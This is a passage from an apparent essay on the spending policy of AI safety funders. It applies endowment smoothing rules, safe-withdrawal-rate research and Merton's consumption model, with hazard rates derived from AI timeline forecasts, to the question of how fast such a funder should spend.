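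The three-year average gives grantees time to find other donors, because their income falls from 10 to 7.5 to 4.8 instead of dropping at once to 2.5. But the fund then pays about a quarter less in the fourth year than it would have under the simple rule, and about a third less in the fifth. It also has much less money left to grow if the shares recover.

A funder with three good years left might be content to spend 14 of its last 25, but it should choose that rate because of its horizon. The moving average raised the payout rate from 10 to 30 percent only because the fund used to be worth more.

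*Endowment Spending Policy* (Peretore and Clivaz, 2022), an article sponsored by the investment manager Commonfund, quotes another argument for smoothing from David Swensen, who ran Yale's endowment from 1985 to 2021. Swensen argued that a sensible spending policy softens the effect of volatility on budgets, so the endowment can take more investment risk in pursuit of higher returns. That may hold for a portfolio like Yale's, in which a 25 percent loss is a very bad year. For a fund that could lose three-quarters of its value, smoothing delays the effect of such a loss on the budget by a year or two, and overspending in the meantime makes the loss worse.

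### When the fund rises

After a gain, smoothing delays spending that the funder has already decided it can afford. Suppose the fund's value jumps and stays at its new level, so the target s × W also jumps. Under the hybrid rule, the gap between actual and target spending shrinks by the same proportion each year. With Yale's weights, and ignoring its limits and its use of year-old data, 80 percent of the gap remains after one year, 51 percent (0.8³) after three, and 33 percent (0.8⁵) after five.

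Even these figures overstate how well the rule works for a funder with five years left, because that funder cares about its total spending over that time, including the early years when the budget is furthest below its target. The last column of the next table gives the share of the planned increase that grantees receive over the five years.

| Rule | Gap closed after 3 years | Gap closed after 5 years | Share of the planned increase paid over 5 years |
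|---|---|---|---|
| Current value only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two-year average | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Three-year average | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Five-year average | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Hybrid, 53% on last year | 85% | 96% | 78% |
| Hybrid, 60% on last year (Stanford) | 78% | 92% | 72% |
| Hybrid, 80% on last year (Yale) | 49% | 67% | 46% |

With Yale's weights, more than half of the planned increase is still in the fund at the end of the five years. If the rule uses year-old data, even more is left, because it closes only 36 percent of the gap in three years and 59 percent in five.

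The AI safety field has recently grown much faster than this. If Coefficient Giving had raised its AI safety target at the start of 2025 from 2024's $168 million to $1 billion, an 80/20 rule would have allowed about $470 million in 2026, less than half of what it expects to commit.

Very large gains are an exception because of Yale's floor. If a fund that starts on target grows by more than about 42 percent in a year, the 80/20 formula gives less than 4 percent of its new value, so the floor applies instead. If the fund doubles, the floor alone closes about half of the gap between the old spending and the new target, once the new value enters the calculation. The cap applies in the same way after a loss of more than about 23 percent. Shares in a single AI company could easily move that much in a year, so a fund that held them and copied Yale's whole policy would often pay a flat 4 or 6.5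 percent of its value a year earlier.

Smoothing delays spending more when the target rate is high. Avery and colleagues calculate that with a 5 percent target and no investment returns, a hybrid takes about 15 years to spend half of any new money, whatever its weights. A simple 5 percent rule would take nearly as long, so most of the delay comes from the low target. At a 30 percent target, a simple rule spends 66 percent of new money in three years, while an 80/20 hybrid that starts from zero spends 30 percent.

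### Lag lengths for a short horizon

Smoothing is useful because grantees cannot change their plans as fast as share prices move. A laboratory signs leases and hires researchers for several years, and it loses much of what it has built if it has to dismiss them. But its payroll depends on its own grant, not on the funder's total budget. A funder can double its total spending while keeping a laboratory's three-year grant steady, and put the extra money into new projects. Smoothing increases in the total therefore does little for existing grantees and mostly delays the new projects.

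The field's limited capacity to absorb money is a good reason to increase spending in steps. But the funder should base those steps on how many good projects it can find and how fast they can hire, rather than on the 80 percent weight Yale chose for its own budget, which reflects neither.

An average of old prices is also a poor guide to what a funder can afford to spend. If share prices move unpredictably, the latest price is the best simple guide to what the shares are worth, and last year's price adds no information. Averaging is more defensible when the latest price is unreliable, as it may be in the first weeks after a stock-market listing, but averaging over a few months should be enough in that case.

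Grantees need notice of cuts, so a funder could raise its budget as soon as the fund grows and lower it gradually when the fund shrinks. Brown and colleagues found roughly the opposite at universities. The funder would then spend more than its target on average, so it would need a lower target or a reserve of safe assets to fund grants while the budget comes down.

A simple way to choose a lag is to compare the average delay with the funder's time horizon. After a lasting rise in the endowment's value, an n-year moving average holds back a total of (n − 1)/2 years' worth of the resulting increase in spending, and a hybrid with weight w holds back w/(1 − w) years' worth. Yale's weights give a delay of four years, or five when the year-old data is included. A five-year delay is tolerable over a century, but it lasts as long as a five-year horizon.

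A reasonable limit on the average lag is a tenth of the time the funder thinks it has, though this is a matter of judgment. A funder that expects to have 20 years could use a five-year average or a hybrid with two-thirds of the weight on last year's budget. One that expects to have five years could use a two-year average or a hybrid with one-third of the weight on last year's budget. In the collapse from 100 to 25, the two-year average would spend 10.2 in three years, while the three-year average would spend 14.1. With only two or three years left, a funder should set its total from the latest value and protect payrolls through the terms of individual grants.

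## Safe withdrawal rates and the order of returns

Many retirees want a predictable income from their savings that rises only with inflation, much as a laboratory with a three-year grant knows what it will receive each year. Financial planners have spent more than thirty years working out how large that income can be. Their answer, the safe withdrawal rate, is the largest share of the initial savings that a retiree could have withdrawn every year, adjusted for inflation, without running out of money over a set number of years in past or simulated markets.

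The most famous safe withdrawal rate is 4 percent. Unlike a university's payout rate, it applies only to the fund's starting value. A retiree with $1 million who follows the 4 percent rule withdraws $40,000 in the first year and the same amount, adjusted for inflation, every year after that, even if the fund shrinks to $500,000.

### Where the 4 percent rule came from

According to *The 4% Rule* (Scott, Sharpe and Watson, 2008), planners once set a retiree's budget with a mortgage calculator and an average rate of return. That method works only if every year is close to average. In 1994 the financial adviser William Bengen instead used market history to calculate how long a mix of large American companies' shares and government bonds, rebalanced every year, would have lasted for people who retired at different dates. A portfolio with 50 to 75 percent in shares had always lasted at least 30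 years if the retiree withdrew 4 percent in the first year and raised that amount with inflation each year. Four percent was therefore a worst-case rate, and most past retirees could have spent more.

Three professors at Trinity University in Texas then measured how often higher rates had worked. Cooley, Hubbard and Walz (1998), in *Retirement Savings*, tested withdrawals of 3 to 12 percent on five mixes of shares and corporate bonds, using returns from 1926 to 1995. They ran each plan through every period of 15, 20, 25 and 30 years in the data, and counted it as a success if any money remained at the end. These are their success rates for a portfolio split equally between shares and bonds, with withdrawals that rise with inflation:

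| First-year withdrawal | 15 years | 20 years | 25 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 5% | 100% | 90% | 80% | 76% |
| 6% | 93% | 75% | 57% | 51% |
| 7% | 79% | 55% | 37% | 17% |
| 10% | 32% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Even with everything in corporate bonds, which seem safe, a 4 percent withdrawal lasted 30 years in only 20 percent of cases, because inflation reduced the bonds' real value. Raising withdrawals to keep up with inflation also drained the portfolio faster. A 7 percent rate from the equal mix lasted 30 years in 17 percent of cases with those raises and in 90 percent without them.

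These percentages are less precise than they look. Seventy years of data contain 41 overlapping 30-year periods but only two that do not overlap. The 95 percent success rate means two of the 41 failed, and one more bad decade could have changed that rate considerably.

### Newer estimates

Bengen has since raised his worst-case withdrawal rate to 4.7 percent, using a wider range of assets. Bankrate reports that only one of roughly 400 past retirement dates required a rate that low. That date was in 1968, just before a run of bear markets and the high inflation of the 1970s. The average past retiree could have started at about 7.1 percent, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Bill Bengen Boosts the “4% rule” to 4.7%* (2025). But at 6 percent, some portfolios failed within 20 years, while many others lasted 50 or more.

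In an interview with ThinkAdvisor (2025), Bengen called 4.7 percent "very meager" and recommended about 5.5 percent for people retiring now. A retiree who started withdrawing at 5.5 percent in 1968 would have run out of money within 30 years, so that advice depends on conditions over the next few decades being better than the worst on record.

All of these figures come from the United States, where markets did unusually well, a warning Dybvig also gave about endowments. In *The safe withdrawal rate*, Anarkulova, Cederburg and colleagues (2025) used returns from 38 developed countries and found that a 65-year-old couple willing to accept a 5 percent chance of running out of money could withdraw only 2.31 percent, or $23,100 a year from $1 million.

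LeCompte, who summarizes investment research for CXO Advisory, describes a 2022 version of the study. That version simulated retirements by joining randomly chosen stretches of real market history, which keeps runs of bad years together. The 4 percent rule failed 17.4 percent of the time on the international data and 3.5 percent on American data. The simulated couples held 60 percent of their money in their own country's shares. Part of the danger therefore came from depending on one national market, and a funder with shares in one company is far less diversified than those couples.

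At a withdrawal rate of 2.31 percent, money that only kept up with inflation would last 43 years. The couple's long life therefore explains only part of the low rate, and the rest comes from the chance that their investments lose value after inflation.

The research firm Morningstar bases its withdrawal rates on forecast returns instead of past returns. Its report *The State of Retirement Income* (2025) simulated 1,000 possible markets and found that the highest withdrawal rate that lasted 30 years in at least 900 of them was 3.9 percent, from portfolios with 30 to 50 percent in shares. Morningstar's earlier estimates ranged from 3.3 percent in 2021 to 4.0 percent in 2023, and historical returns would have given 4.4 percent for an equal mix of shares and bonds. For a 35-year retirement, the rate drops to 3.5 percent, which *Uncomfortable Math* (Beren, 2026) converts to about $2,900 a month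 from $1 million.

The estimates range from 2.3 to 5.5 percent because researchers disagree about which markets the future will resemble and how much risk of ruin is acceptable. But the researchers all treat the order of returns as important, and a funder can use that part of the theory even if its horizon is very different from 30 years.

### Why early losses do more damage

Someone who retired in the second half of 1929 with everything in American shares could have withdrawn only 3.4 percent a year for 30 years. For someone who retired in July 1932, Morningstar puts the figure at 18 percent. The two retirements overlapped for about 27 years, and the main difference is that the first began with the crash and the second after it.

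A short derivation shows why those few years mattered so much. Suppose a fund starts with W₀ and pays out a fixed sum C at the start of each year for n years. Let Gₜ be what one dollar would grow to in t years if nobody withdrew anything, so that

G₀ = 1, G₁ = 1 + r₁, G₂ = (1 + r₁)(1 + r₂), and so on.

To pay C after t years, the fund needs C/Gₜ at the beginning. If shares double before the payment is due, half of C is enough, and if they halve, the fund needs twice C. The starting fund has to cover all n payments, so

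C × (1/G₀ + 1/G₁ + … + 1/Gₙ₋₁) ≤ W₀.

The largest constant withdrawal is therefore

C = W₀ / (1/G₀ + 1/G₁ + … + 1/Gₙ₋₁),

or starting wealth divided by the sum of the reciprocals of cumulative returns. The first year's return, r₁, appears in every term except the first, so a bad first year makes every later payment more expensive. The final year's return appears in none of them, because the last payment has already left the fund. This is the source of sequence-of-returns risk, the danger that bad returns come early, while a fixed sum is being withdrawn each year.

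Suppose a fund of 100 pays out 20 at the start of each year for three years, with returns of +100, 0 and −50 percent. After the first payment, the remaining 80 doubles to 160. The second payment leaves 140, which earns nothing. The third leaves 120, which halves to 60.

If the returns come in the reverse order, the first payment leaves 80, which halves to 40. The second leaves 20, which earns nothing. The third takes the last 20, so the fund is empty before the 100 percent gain in the final year. Without withdrawals, the fund would have ended at 100 in either order.

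The formula gives the largest possible yearly withdrawal in each case. With the gain first, the reciprocals are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which add up to 2, so the fund could have paid 50 a year. With the loss first, they are 1, 2 and 2, which add up to 5, so it could have paid only 20 a year.

In Cooley and colleagues' data, an investor who held only shares and began withdrawing 5 percent of the starting fund each year in 1929, without raising the amount for inflation, ran out of money within 15 years. All 15 withdrawals would have totaled only 75 percent of the original fund.

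Morningstar's simulations of an all-share portfolio show the same pattern. In nearly 70 percent of the runs that failed, the investments had lost value by the end of the fifth year. Among runs with a gain over those five years, only about 4 percent later failed.

### Fixed sums and fixed percentages

The order of returns does not affect the final value of a fund that spends a fixed percentage. If it pays out a share s at the start of every year, its value after n years is

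W₀ × (1 − s)ⁿ × Gₙ.

Gₙ is the product of all the yearly returns, and a product is the same in any order. The order still affects how much the fund spends along the way, as the same example shows:

| Rule and order of returns | Spending in each year | Total spent | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 20, gain first | 20, 20, 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Fixed 20, loss first | 20, 20, 20 | 60 | 0 |
| 20% of value, gain first | 20, 32, 25.6 | 77.6 | 51.2 |
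| 20% of value, loss first | 20, 8, 6.4 | 34.4 | 51.2 |

Under the percentage rule, grantees receive less than half as much when the loss comes first. The fund cannot run out, but Morningstar notes that its payments could become trivially small. Under the fixed rule, grantees receive the same 60 in either order, and the whole difference falls on the fund's balance. A funder therefore takes on sequence-of-returns risk when it promises fixed sums, and can avoid most of it by not setting each year's budget in advance.

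Elm Wealth compared spending a fixed sum each year with spending a fixed percentage of a fund's current value, using its portfolio with an expected real return of 5.1 percent. A $100 fund that pays $5.10 a year, adjusted for inflation, has roughly an even chance of running out within 35 years. Elm Wealth also estimated that the fixed sum would need 22 percent more starting money to do as much good over a century as spending 5.1 percent of current value.

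### A steady income from unsteady assets

Scott, Sharpe and Watson argue that the 4 percent rule wastes money even when it succeeds, because it funds constant spending from a volatile portfolio. They test the rule in a model with two assets: a riskless bond that returns 2 percent after inflation, and a market portfolio that returns 6 percent on average with a volatility of 12 percent. A retiree who buys only the bonds can withdraw 4.46 percent at the end of each year for 30 years, with no chance of failure.

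A retiree who puts everything in the market portfolio and withdraws 4 percent runs out of money 5.7 percent of the time. In many of the other cases, the retiree leaves behind a large sum they never planned to spend. Using option-pricing methods, Scott and colleagues calculate that 18.8 percent of the retiree's starting wealth in effect pays for these surpluses.

Another 2.5 percent goes to waste because the spending depends on the order of returns. In one simulation of a 4.46 percent withdrawal, the market returned just 0.2 percent a year and the retiree still received the thirtieth payment in full. In another, it returned 6.9 percent a year and the retiree had nothing left by the thirtieth payment. Investors can expect a higher average return for bearing the risk of a poor market, but in standard theory they get no reward for bearing the risk of a bad order. A plan that adds this second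 risk therefore costs more than it needs to.

Altogether, the model implies that a retiree with $100 could buy the same chances of each level of spending for $78.70. This would require frequent trading or options that few households can buy. Regardless of these details, somebody who needs a fixed sum should hold assets that will reliably pay it, and somebody who prefers risky assets should let spending rise and fall with their value.

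How strong the objection is depends on what safe bonds return after inflation. If they return nothing, as Elm Wealth assumed in 2021, they support yearly withdrawals of only 3.3 percent of the starting balance for 30 years, and a retiree who needs 4 percent has to take some risk. By September 2025, inflation-protected US government bonds could support 4.5 percent, more than the 3.9 percent from Morningstar's best portfolio. The bonds leave nothing after 30 years, which matters to a retiree with heirs but not to a funder who plans to spend everything.

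### What multi-year grants add

Cooley and colleagues expected retirees to change their plans as markets moved, and wrote that choosing a withdrawal rate is "not a matter of contract but rather a matter of ...". A multi-year grant makes a funder's spending much more like a contract. A retiree whose savings halve can put off replacing the car, but a funder who has promised a laboratory three years of salaries still owes that money after a similar loss.

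The payout rate does not show how much a funder has promised to pay in future years. Suppose a fund of 100 spends 20 a year through three-year grants, paid in equal yearly parts, and a third of the grants come up for renewal each year. After this year's payments, the fund has 80 left and owes 13.3 next year and 6.7 the year after, or 20 in total. If its shares then fall by 75 percent, the fund has 20 left, which covers the payments it owes but leaves nothing for renewals or new grants.

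With five-year grants, the same fund would owe 40 after this year's payments, so a 50 percent fall would have the same effect. With one-year grants, it would owe nothing and could cut its budget in line with its assets. In general, a funder that spends B a year through evenly staggered k-year grants owes B × (k − 1)/2 after each year's payments. Lengthening its grants from three years to six would raise that debt from B to 2.5B.

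Funders can still make long grants, since a foundation worth billions can usually bear a fall in share prices more easily than a small research group can. But the debt from a long grant is a fixed sum, so the case that Scott and colleagues make for retirees using safe assets applies here too. A funder can limit the risk by holding a reserve or by cutting uncommitted spending after a fall. A funder who does neither is relying on good returns in the first few years.

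### Five years instead of thirty

The 4 percent figure has little relevance to most AI safety funders because it assumes a 30-year horizon and a diversified portfolio. But the formula for the largest withdrawal works for any horizon. If investments earn nothing after inflation, every G equals 1 and the formula reduces to W₀/n. A fund with a five-year horizon can pay 20 percent of its starting value each year, and one with a ten-year horizon can pay 10 percent.

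| Years of payments | Zero real return | Steady 2% | Steady 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0% | 20.8% | 22.0% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 10.9% | 12.3% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 4.4% | 6.2% |

A steady return of 5 percent nearly doubles what the fund can pay over 30 years but adds only a tenth over five years, because the fund spends most of its money before it has had time to grow. A funder with a short horizon therefore has much less reason than a retiree to take investment risk to raise its payments.

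Leftover money also has different consequences for retirees and funders. A retiree who dies with savings has at least had a secure income and can leave the rest to family. If a funder expects its grants to lose most of their value after five years, any money it still has then has largely been wasted. At zero real return, a funder who followed the 4 percent rule for five years would still have 80 percent of its money.

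But 20 percent is safe only if the fund keeps its value, and a fund held in one company's shares may not. The next table shows the largest constant payment a five-year fund can make if its shares fall once and otherwise earn nothing.

| Year of the fall | Shares lose 50% | Shares lose 75% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11.1% | 5.9% |
| Second | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Third | 14.3% | 9.1% |
| Fourth | 16.7% | 12.5% |
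| Fifth | 20.0% | 20.0% |

When a fund is spent over five years, with a payment at the start of each year, a fall in the first year affects four of the five payments, while a fall in the fifth does no harm because the last payment has already been made. In the standard model, a share with a volatility of 60 percent loses at least half its value in roughly one year in eight, even if its average real return is 20 percent. A funder who promised to pay out 20 percent of the original fund each year, lost half the fund in the first year and earned nothing afterwards would make three full payments and have nothing left for the last two.

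Even a funder who knew the horizon would be exactly five years would have no good fixed sum to spend each year from such a share. To keep its promises through a 75 percent fall in the first year, it could spend at most 5.9 percent of its starting money each year, not much more than a retiree with 30 years to fund. If the shares instead held their value and earned nothing, about 70 percent of the money would be unspent after five years.

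## The spending rate when the end date is unknown

No AI safety funder knows how long its grants will keep mattering. Retirees have a similar problem because they don't know how long they will live. Economists worked out in the 1960s how people in that position should spend.

### Discounting by the chance of death

In *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, Yaari (1965) studied a person who may die at any time. Such a person should value future spending in proportion to the chance of being alive to enjoy it. With a 10 percent chance of dying each year, spending planned for five years from now counts for 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of the same spending today. Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury (2012), in *Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic Force of Mortality*, explain that the death rate adds to the person's existing discount rate.

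Robert Merton (1971) proved this for a constant death rate. A person with a 20 percent annual death rate, and so a life expectancy of five more years, should plan as if they were immortal but discounted the future by 20 percent a year.

For an AI safety funder, the equivalent of death is the end of the period in which spending matters. That period might end because AI systems have taken over safety research, because companies and governments have made the decisive choices, or because of a catastrophe. These outcomes have very different consequences for the world, but they affect a budget in the same way if leftover money is useless.

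### From timelines to hazard rates

The hazard rate, h, is the yearly rate at which the period ends, given that it hasn't ended yet. If h is constant, the chance that the period is still going after t years is e^(−ht). This falls to one half at the median date, so

h = ln 2 / median number of years left.

If the median time until the period ends is three years, the hazard rate is 23 percent a year. A median of five years gives 14 percent, and ten years gives 7 percent. These are continuous rates, so the chance of the period ending within the first year is slightly lower, at 21, 13 and 7 percent after rounding.

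Recent forecasts give a much wider range. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. The forecast was made in November, 14 months before the start of 2028, so it implies a hazard rate of roughly 38 to 92 percent a year. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system was November 2030 in a 2026 snapshot. That leaves about four years, which implies a hazard rate of 17 percent a year.

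The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a far later date. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work) would arrive before 2100. If it did, the median expert expected it around 2050. A 24-year median gives a hazard rate of 3 percent a year, or slightly less after allowing for the 20 percent chance that it doesn't arrive this century.

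Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that AI experts had expected too little progress and superforecasters had expected even less, which counts against the slowest forecasts. But none of these forecasts is about the date when grants stop being useful. A funder might expect that date to come before general AI, if the important decisions happen early, or several years after it.

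The formula also assumes a constant hazard rate, which few forecasters believe. Metaculus's median and quartiles imply a rate of about 15 percent a year between March 2028 and November 2030, and 12 percent from then until October 2036. The rate falls because people are unsure which theory of AI progress is right, and each year without general AI makes the slower theories more likely. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply a rate that rises at first, from about 1.7 percent a year before 2039 to 2.6 percent over the next decade.

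### Merton's rule with a hazard rate

Besides the hazard rate, a funder needs to consider investment returns and how quickly extra spending loses its value. Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, combined these in a formula for the best payout rate. With a constant hazard rate added, it is

payout rate = [ρ + h − (1 − γ)R] / γ.

- ρ is pure time preference, which Tobin's trustees set at zero. A funder who thought that preventing a disaster in 2035 was as good as preventing one in 2027 would do the same.
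- h is the hazard rate.
- R is the certainty-equivalent return, μ − γσ²/2 for a fixed portfolio.
- γ is the diminishing-returns parameter, which is higher when extra spending loses its value faster.

The formula follows from a result about permanent funds. If a fund always spends a share s of its value W, the average of W^(1−γ) grows at the rate (1 − γ)(R − s). The benefit of spending sW is proportional to (sW)^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), and the funder discounts it at the rate ρ + h. Adding up the benefits over all future years gives a total proportional to

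s^(1−γ) / {(1 − γ) × [ρ + h − (1 − γ)(R − s)]}.

This total is largest when s equals the expression in square brackets, and solving that equation for s gives the formula. If ρ and h are both zero, the formula reduces to (1 − 1/γ)R, the rate for trustees who weigh all generations equally.

For γ above 1, the payout rate is a weighted average of ρ + h and R, with equal weights at γ = 2. In the next table, ρ is zero and h is 20 percent.

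| Certainty-equivalent return R | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 25% |

Higher returns make a funder with γ = 2 spend faster and a funder with γ = 0.5 spend more slowly. When returns are higher, each dollar saved will buy more later, which favors waiting. But the fund will also be richer later, so an extra dollar will do less good then, which favors spending now. Merton showed that the first effect is stronger when γ is below 1, the second is stronger when γ is above 1, and the two cancel exactly at γ = 1.

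Two funders can therefore agree that AI shares will rise quickly and that time is short, yet disagree about whether to spend faster. Fast investment growth is a sound reason to wait only for a funder whose γ is below 1. At γ = 0.5, the payout rate would fall to zero at a return of 40 percent. At higher returns, the funder could always do better by waiting a little longer, so no best plan exists.

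The value of γ also determines how strongly a funder should react to shorter timelines. Each extra percentage point of hazard raises the payout rate by 1/γ points. With R at 5 percent, the rates are:

| Median years left | Hazard rate | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 41% | 23% | 14% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% | 14% | 9% |
| 10 | 7% | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| 30 | 2% | wait | 2% | 4% |

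A funder with γ = 2 that revised its median estimate of the end date from ten years away to three would raise its payout rate from 6 to 14 percent. With γ = 0.5, the same revision would raise the rate from 9 to 41 percent.

Both tables treat R as given, but for a fund that cannot change its portfolio, R depends on γ. In the earlier example of a share with an expected real return of 20 percent and a volatility of 60 percent, the certainty-equivalent return at γ = 2 is −16 percent, so with a 20 percent hazard rate the fund should pay out only 2 percent a year. This is a form of precautionary saving. The funder holds back now because a crash could leave it with very little money, when each dollar would be most valuable. If it could sell three-quarters of the shares and earn a riskless 2 percent on the proceeds, R would rise to 4.25 percent and the best payout rate to about 12 percent. For this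 funder, permission to sell would matter more than a large change in timelines.

### Choosing γ

The right γ depends on how the value of grants changes as spending across the field grows, and on how much of that spending the funder controls. Coefficient Giving's view that staff time limits its grantmaking suggests a high γ, at least for sudden increases. A funder who could name many large projects of nearly equal quality would choose a low γ.

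A small donor should use a γ close to zero even if the field's γ is high, because adding $50,000 to a field that spends hundreds of millions hardly changes the value of the next dollar. As γ approaches zero, Merton's rule implies that the donor should give everything now if ρ + h is greater than the expected return, and keep everything invested if it is smaller. With a hazard rate of 20 percent and an expected return of 10 percent, the donor should give everything now. If the field's spending is about to grow, the case for giving now is stronger, because later dollars will be worth less than present ones.

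Merton's formula also uses γ to measure both aversion to risk and unwillingness to let spending vary from year to year, but a funder might be cautious about one and relaxed about the other. Harcourt, Ulm and Daglish, in *Optimal Investment-Consumption Strategies under Uncertain Lifetimes*, use a more general model that separates the two. In models of that kind, a funder's willingness to move spending between years determines whether a higher return speeds up or slows down its spending.

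### If the date were known

Merton also solved the problem for a person who knows the date of death. If T years are left and v is the payout rate that the formula would give without a final date, the payout rate is

v / (1 − e^(−vT)).

When v is zero, this becomes 1/T, or an equal share of the fund for each remaining year. The rate rises as the date approaches, in this case from 20 percent with five years left to 50 percent with two. Under a constant hazard rate, the payout rate never rises, because a funder who gets through another year can still expect as many more years as before.

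This table compares a 20 percent annual hazard rate, which leaves five years on average, with a known end date five years away. Both cases use a certainty-equivalent return of 5 percent and no pure time preference.

| What the funder believes | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end comes in exactly five years | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| The end could come at any time, five years away on average | 35% | 20% | 12.5% |

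At γ = 2, not knowing the end date cuts the initial payout rate by more than two-fifths, because the period has about a one-in-seven chance of lasting more than ten years and the funder doesn't want to have almost no money left for those years. At γ = 0.5, the funder is less worried about very lean years and spends quickly while it is sure the money matters. Dividing a fund by the expected number of years left is therefore right only when γ is 1.

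A funder can combine a hazard rate with a final date. Suppose it faces a 20 percent hazard rate and is certain that nothing it does after ten years will matter. At γ = 2 and R = 5 percent, v is 12.5 percent, and the final date raises the initial payout rate to 17.5 percent. A more distant final date has little effect, since one 20 years away would raise the rate only to 13.6 percent.

### Retirees who fear a long life

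The contrast between γ = 0.5 and γ = 2 is familiar from research on retirement. Milevsky and Huang (2011), in *Spending Retirement on Planet Vulcan*, imagined a world where investments earn a guaranteed 2.5 percent after inflation and only the length of life is unknown. They called the fear of outliving one's savings "longevity risk aversion" and measured it with γ.

In the model, a 65-year-old with $100 and no pension should spend about $6.33 in the first year if γ is 1, $4.61 if it is 4, and $4.12 if it is 8. Spending then falls with age in proportion to the probability of surviving to that age, raised to the power 1/γ. At γ = 4, it drops to $4.44 a year at 75, $3.59 at 90 and $2.18 at 100. The retiree plans smaller budgets for ages they probably won't reach, but the budgets shrink much less than the odds of survival do. Only 5 percent of these 65-year-olds live to 100, yet the budget for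 that age is 47 percent of the first year's.

This caution means that a retiree with γ = 4 acts as if the most likely age of death were about 102 instead of 89. Merton's rule has a similar effect because it divides the hazard rate, h, by γ. A funder with γ = 2 and a 20 percent hazard rate treats the end as if it were ten years away on average instead of five.

Other income makes a retiree less cautious. With $1 million in savings and γ = 4, Milevsky and Huang's retiree withdraws 4.6 percent in the first year without a pension and 5.6 percent with a pension of $50,000 a year. The pension will still pay for food and rent if the savings run out. Later donations from others could do the same for an AI safety funder. A funder that expects Anthropic's employees to support the field from 2027 can spend its own fund faster, since its grantees would still have some support if the fund ran out. However,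 the employees have not promised AI safety any particular share, whereas a pension is a contract.

Retirees can buy an annuity, which pays a fixed income for life, but funders have no equivalent. In Milevsky and Huang's model, $100 buys an income of $6.33 a year. Insurers can offer annuities because the money left by customers who die early helps pay those who live long. They could not pool the risk of AI timelines this way, because the period in which safety spending matters would end for all their customers at about the same time.

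### Hazard rates that rise or fall

Human death rates rise steeply with age, from 0.8 percent a year at 65 to 32 percent at 100 in Huang and colleagues' example, so the retirement models already deal with a changing hazard rate. Harcourt and colleagues show that the best payout rate is one divided by the value of an annuity. If S(t) is the chance that the period is still going after t years, and v is the payout rate that Merton's rule would give with h = 0, then

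payout rate = 1 / ∫ S(t)^(1/γ) e^(−vt) dt,

where the integral runs over all future years. Merton's rule and the known-date formula are both special cases. Kirusheva, Huang and Salisbury (2022), in *Retirement spending problem under Habit Formation Model*, give an equivalent solution for a retiree with a rising death rate and a fixed share of savings in risky assets.

With γ = 1 and no pure time preference, the integral is the average number of years left. Suppose a funder puts the hazard rate at 5 percent for the next three years and 40 percent after that. The average time left is about five years, so the payout rate should start at 20 percent and rise to 40 percent by the fourth year. A funder who used only the current hazard rate would start at 5 percent and still hold most of its money when the hazard rate rose.

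A falling hazard rate has the opposite effect, which can be very large. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave the dates by which they thought an automated coder had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arriving (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). An automated coder is an AI system that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The table is calculated assuming that the period ends when the automated coder arrives, that the hazard rate is constant between the stated dates, and that γ is 1.

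| Forecaster | Median date | 90 percent sure by | Payout rate from the median alone | Payout rate from all three dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2027 | April 2030 | 55% | 58% |
| Halstead | January 2029 | January 2050 | 29% | 12% |
| Lifland | January 2030 | October 2070 | 20% | 7% |

The simple conversion from a median date to a payout rate works well for Kokotajlo's forecast, but it gives a rate about three times too high for Lifland's, because Lifland's hazard rate drops from about 23 percent a year before 2030 to 4 percent afterward. A funder who shared Lifland's forecast would have to keep a large reserve for the decades when the work might continue. A median date is therefore not enough to set a budget, and a board that asks its advisers for timelines should ask for late dates as well as the median.

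The 7 percent rate depends on giving full weight to spending in the 2050s and 2060s. A foundation might lose interest in AI safety long before then, or its future staff might choose grants badly. Such risks add to the hazard rate. If they came to 3 percent a year, the payout rate for Lifland's forecast would rise from 7 to 11 percent.

### Forecasts that change

Forecasts can also change quickly. The AI Futures Project's November forecast came less than three months after its August one and gave much shorter timelines, mainly because of new evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Even in the most aggressive of the group's August models, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was less than 4 percent.

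Huang and colleagues studied how a retiree should prepare for news of this kind. They compared two people who, as seen from today, have the same chance of surviving to each future age. The first person's death rate follows a fixed path. The second person's changes unpredictably, and they can adjust their spending as it does. If γ is above 1, the second person should spend more now than the first, knowing that they can cut back if a longer life becomes likely. If γ is below 1, they should spend less now and be ready to spend faster if a shorter life becomes likely. At γ = 1, both should start at the same rate.

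In Huang and colleagues' numerical examples, the effect was fairly small. It may be larger for AI safety funders, since AI timelines can move more in three months than a healthy retiree's life expectancy does in years. The effect also depends on the funder being able to adjust its spending. A funder with γ = 2 who has committed most of its fund to five-year grants can't cut back when timelines lengthen, so it has less reason to start with a high spending rate.

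### Money that is still useful afterward

So far, money left at the end has been worthless. Merton's known-date solution allows it to keep some value, through a number written ε. Merton introduced ε mainly for mathematical convenience, but it has a practical meaning here. When v is zero, leftover money is worth as much as if the funder could spread it evenly over ε more years of useful grants. The payout rate is then

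1 / (T + ε).

With five years left, the spending rate is 20 percent if ε = 0, 17 percent if ε = 1, and 10 percent if ε = 5. The same calculation works for an unknown end date if γ = 1 and ρ = 0, using the average number of years left, 1/h, instead of T.

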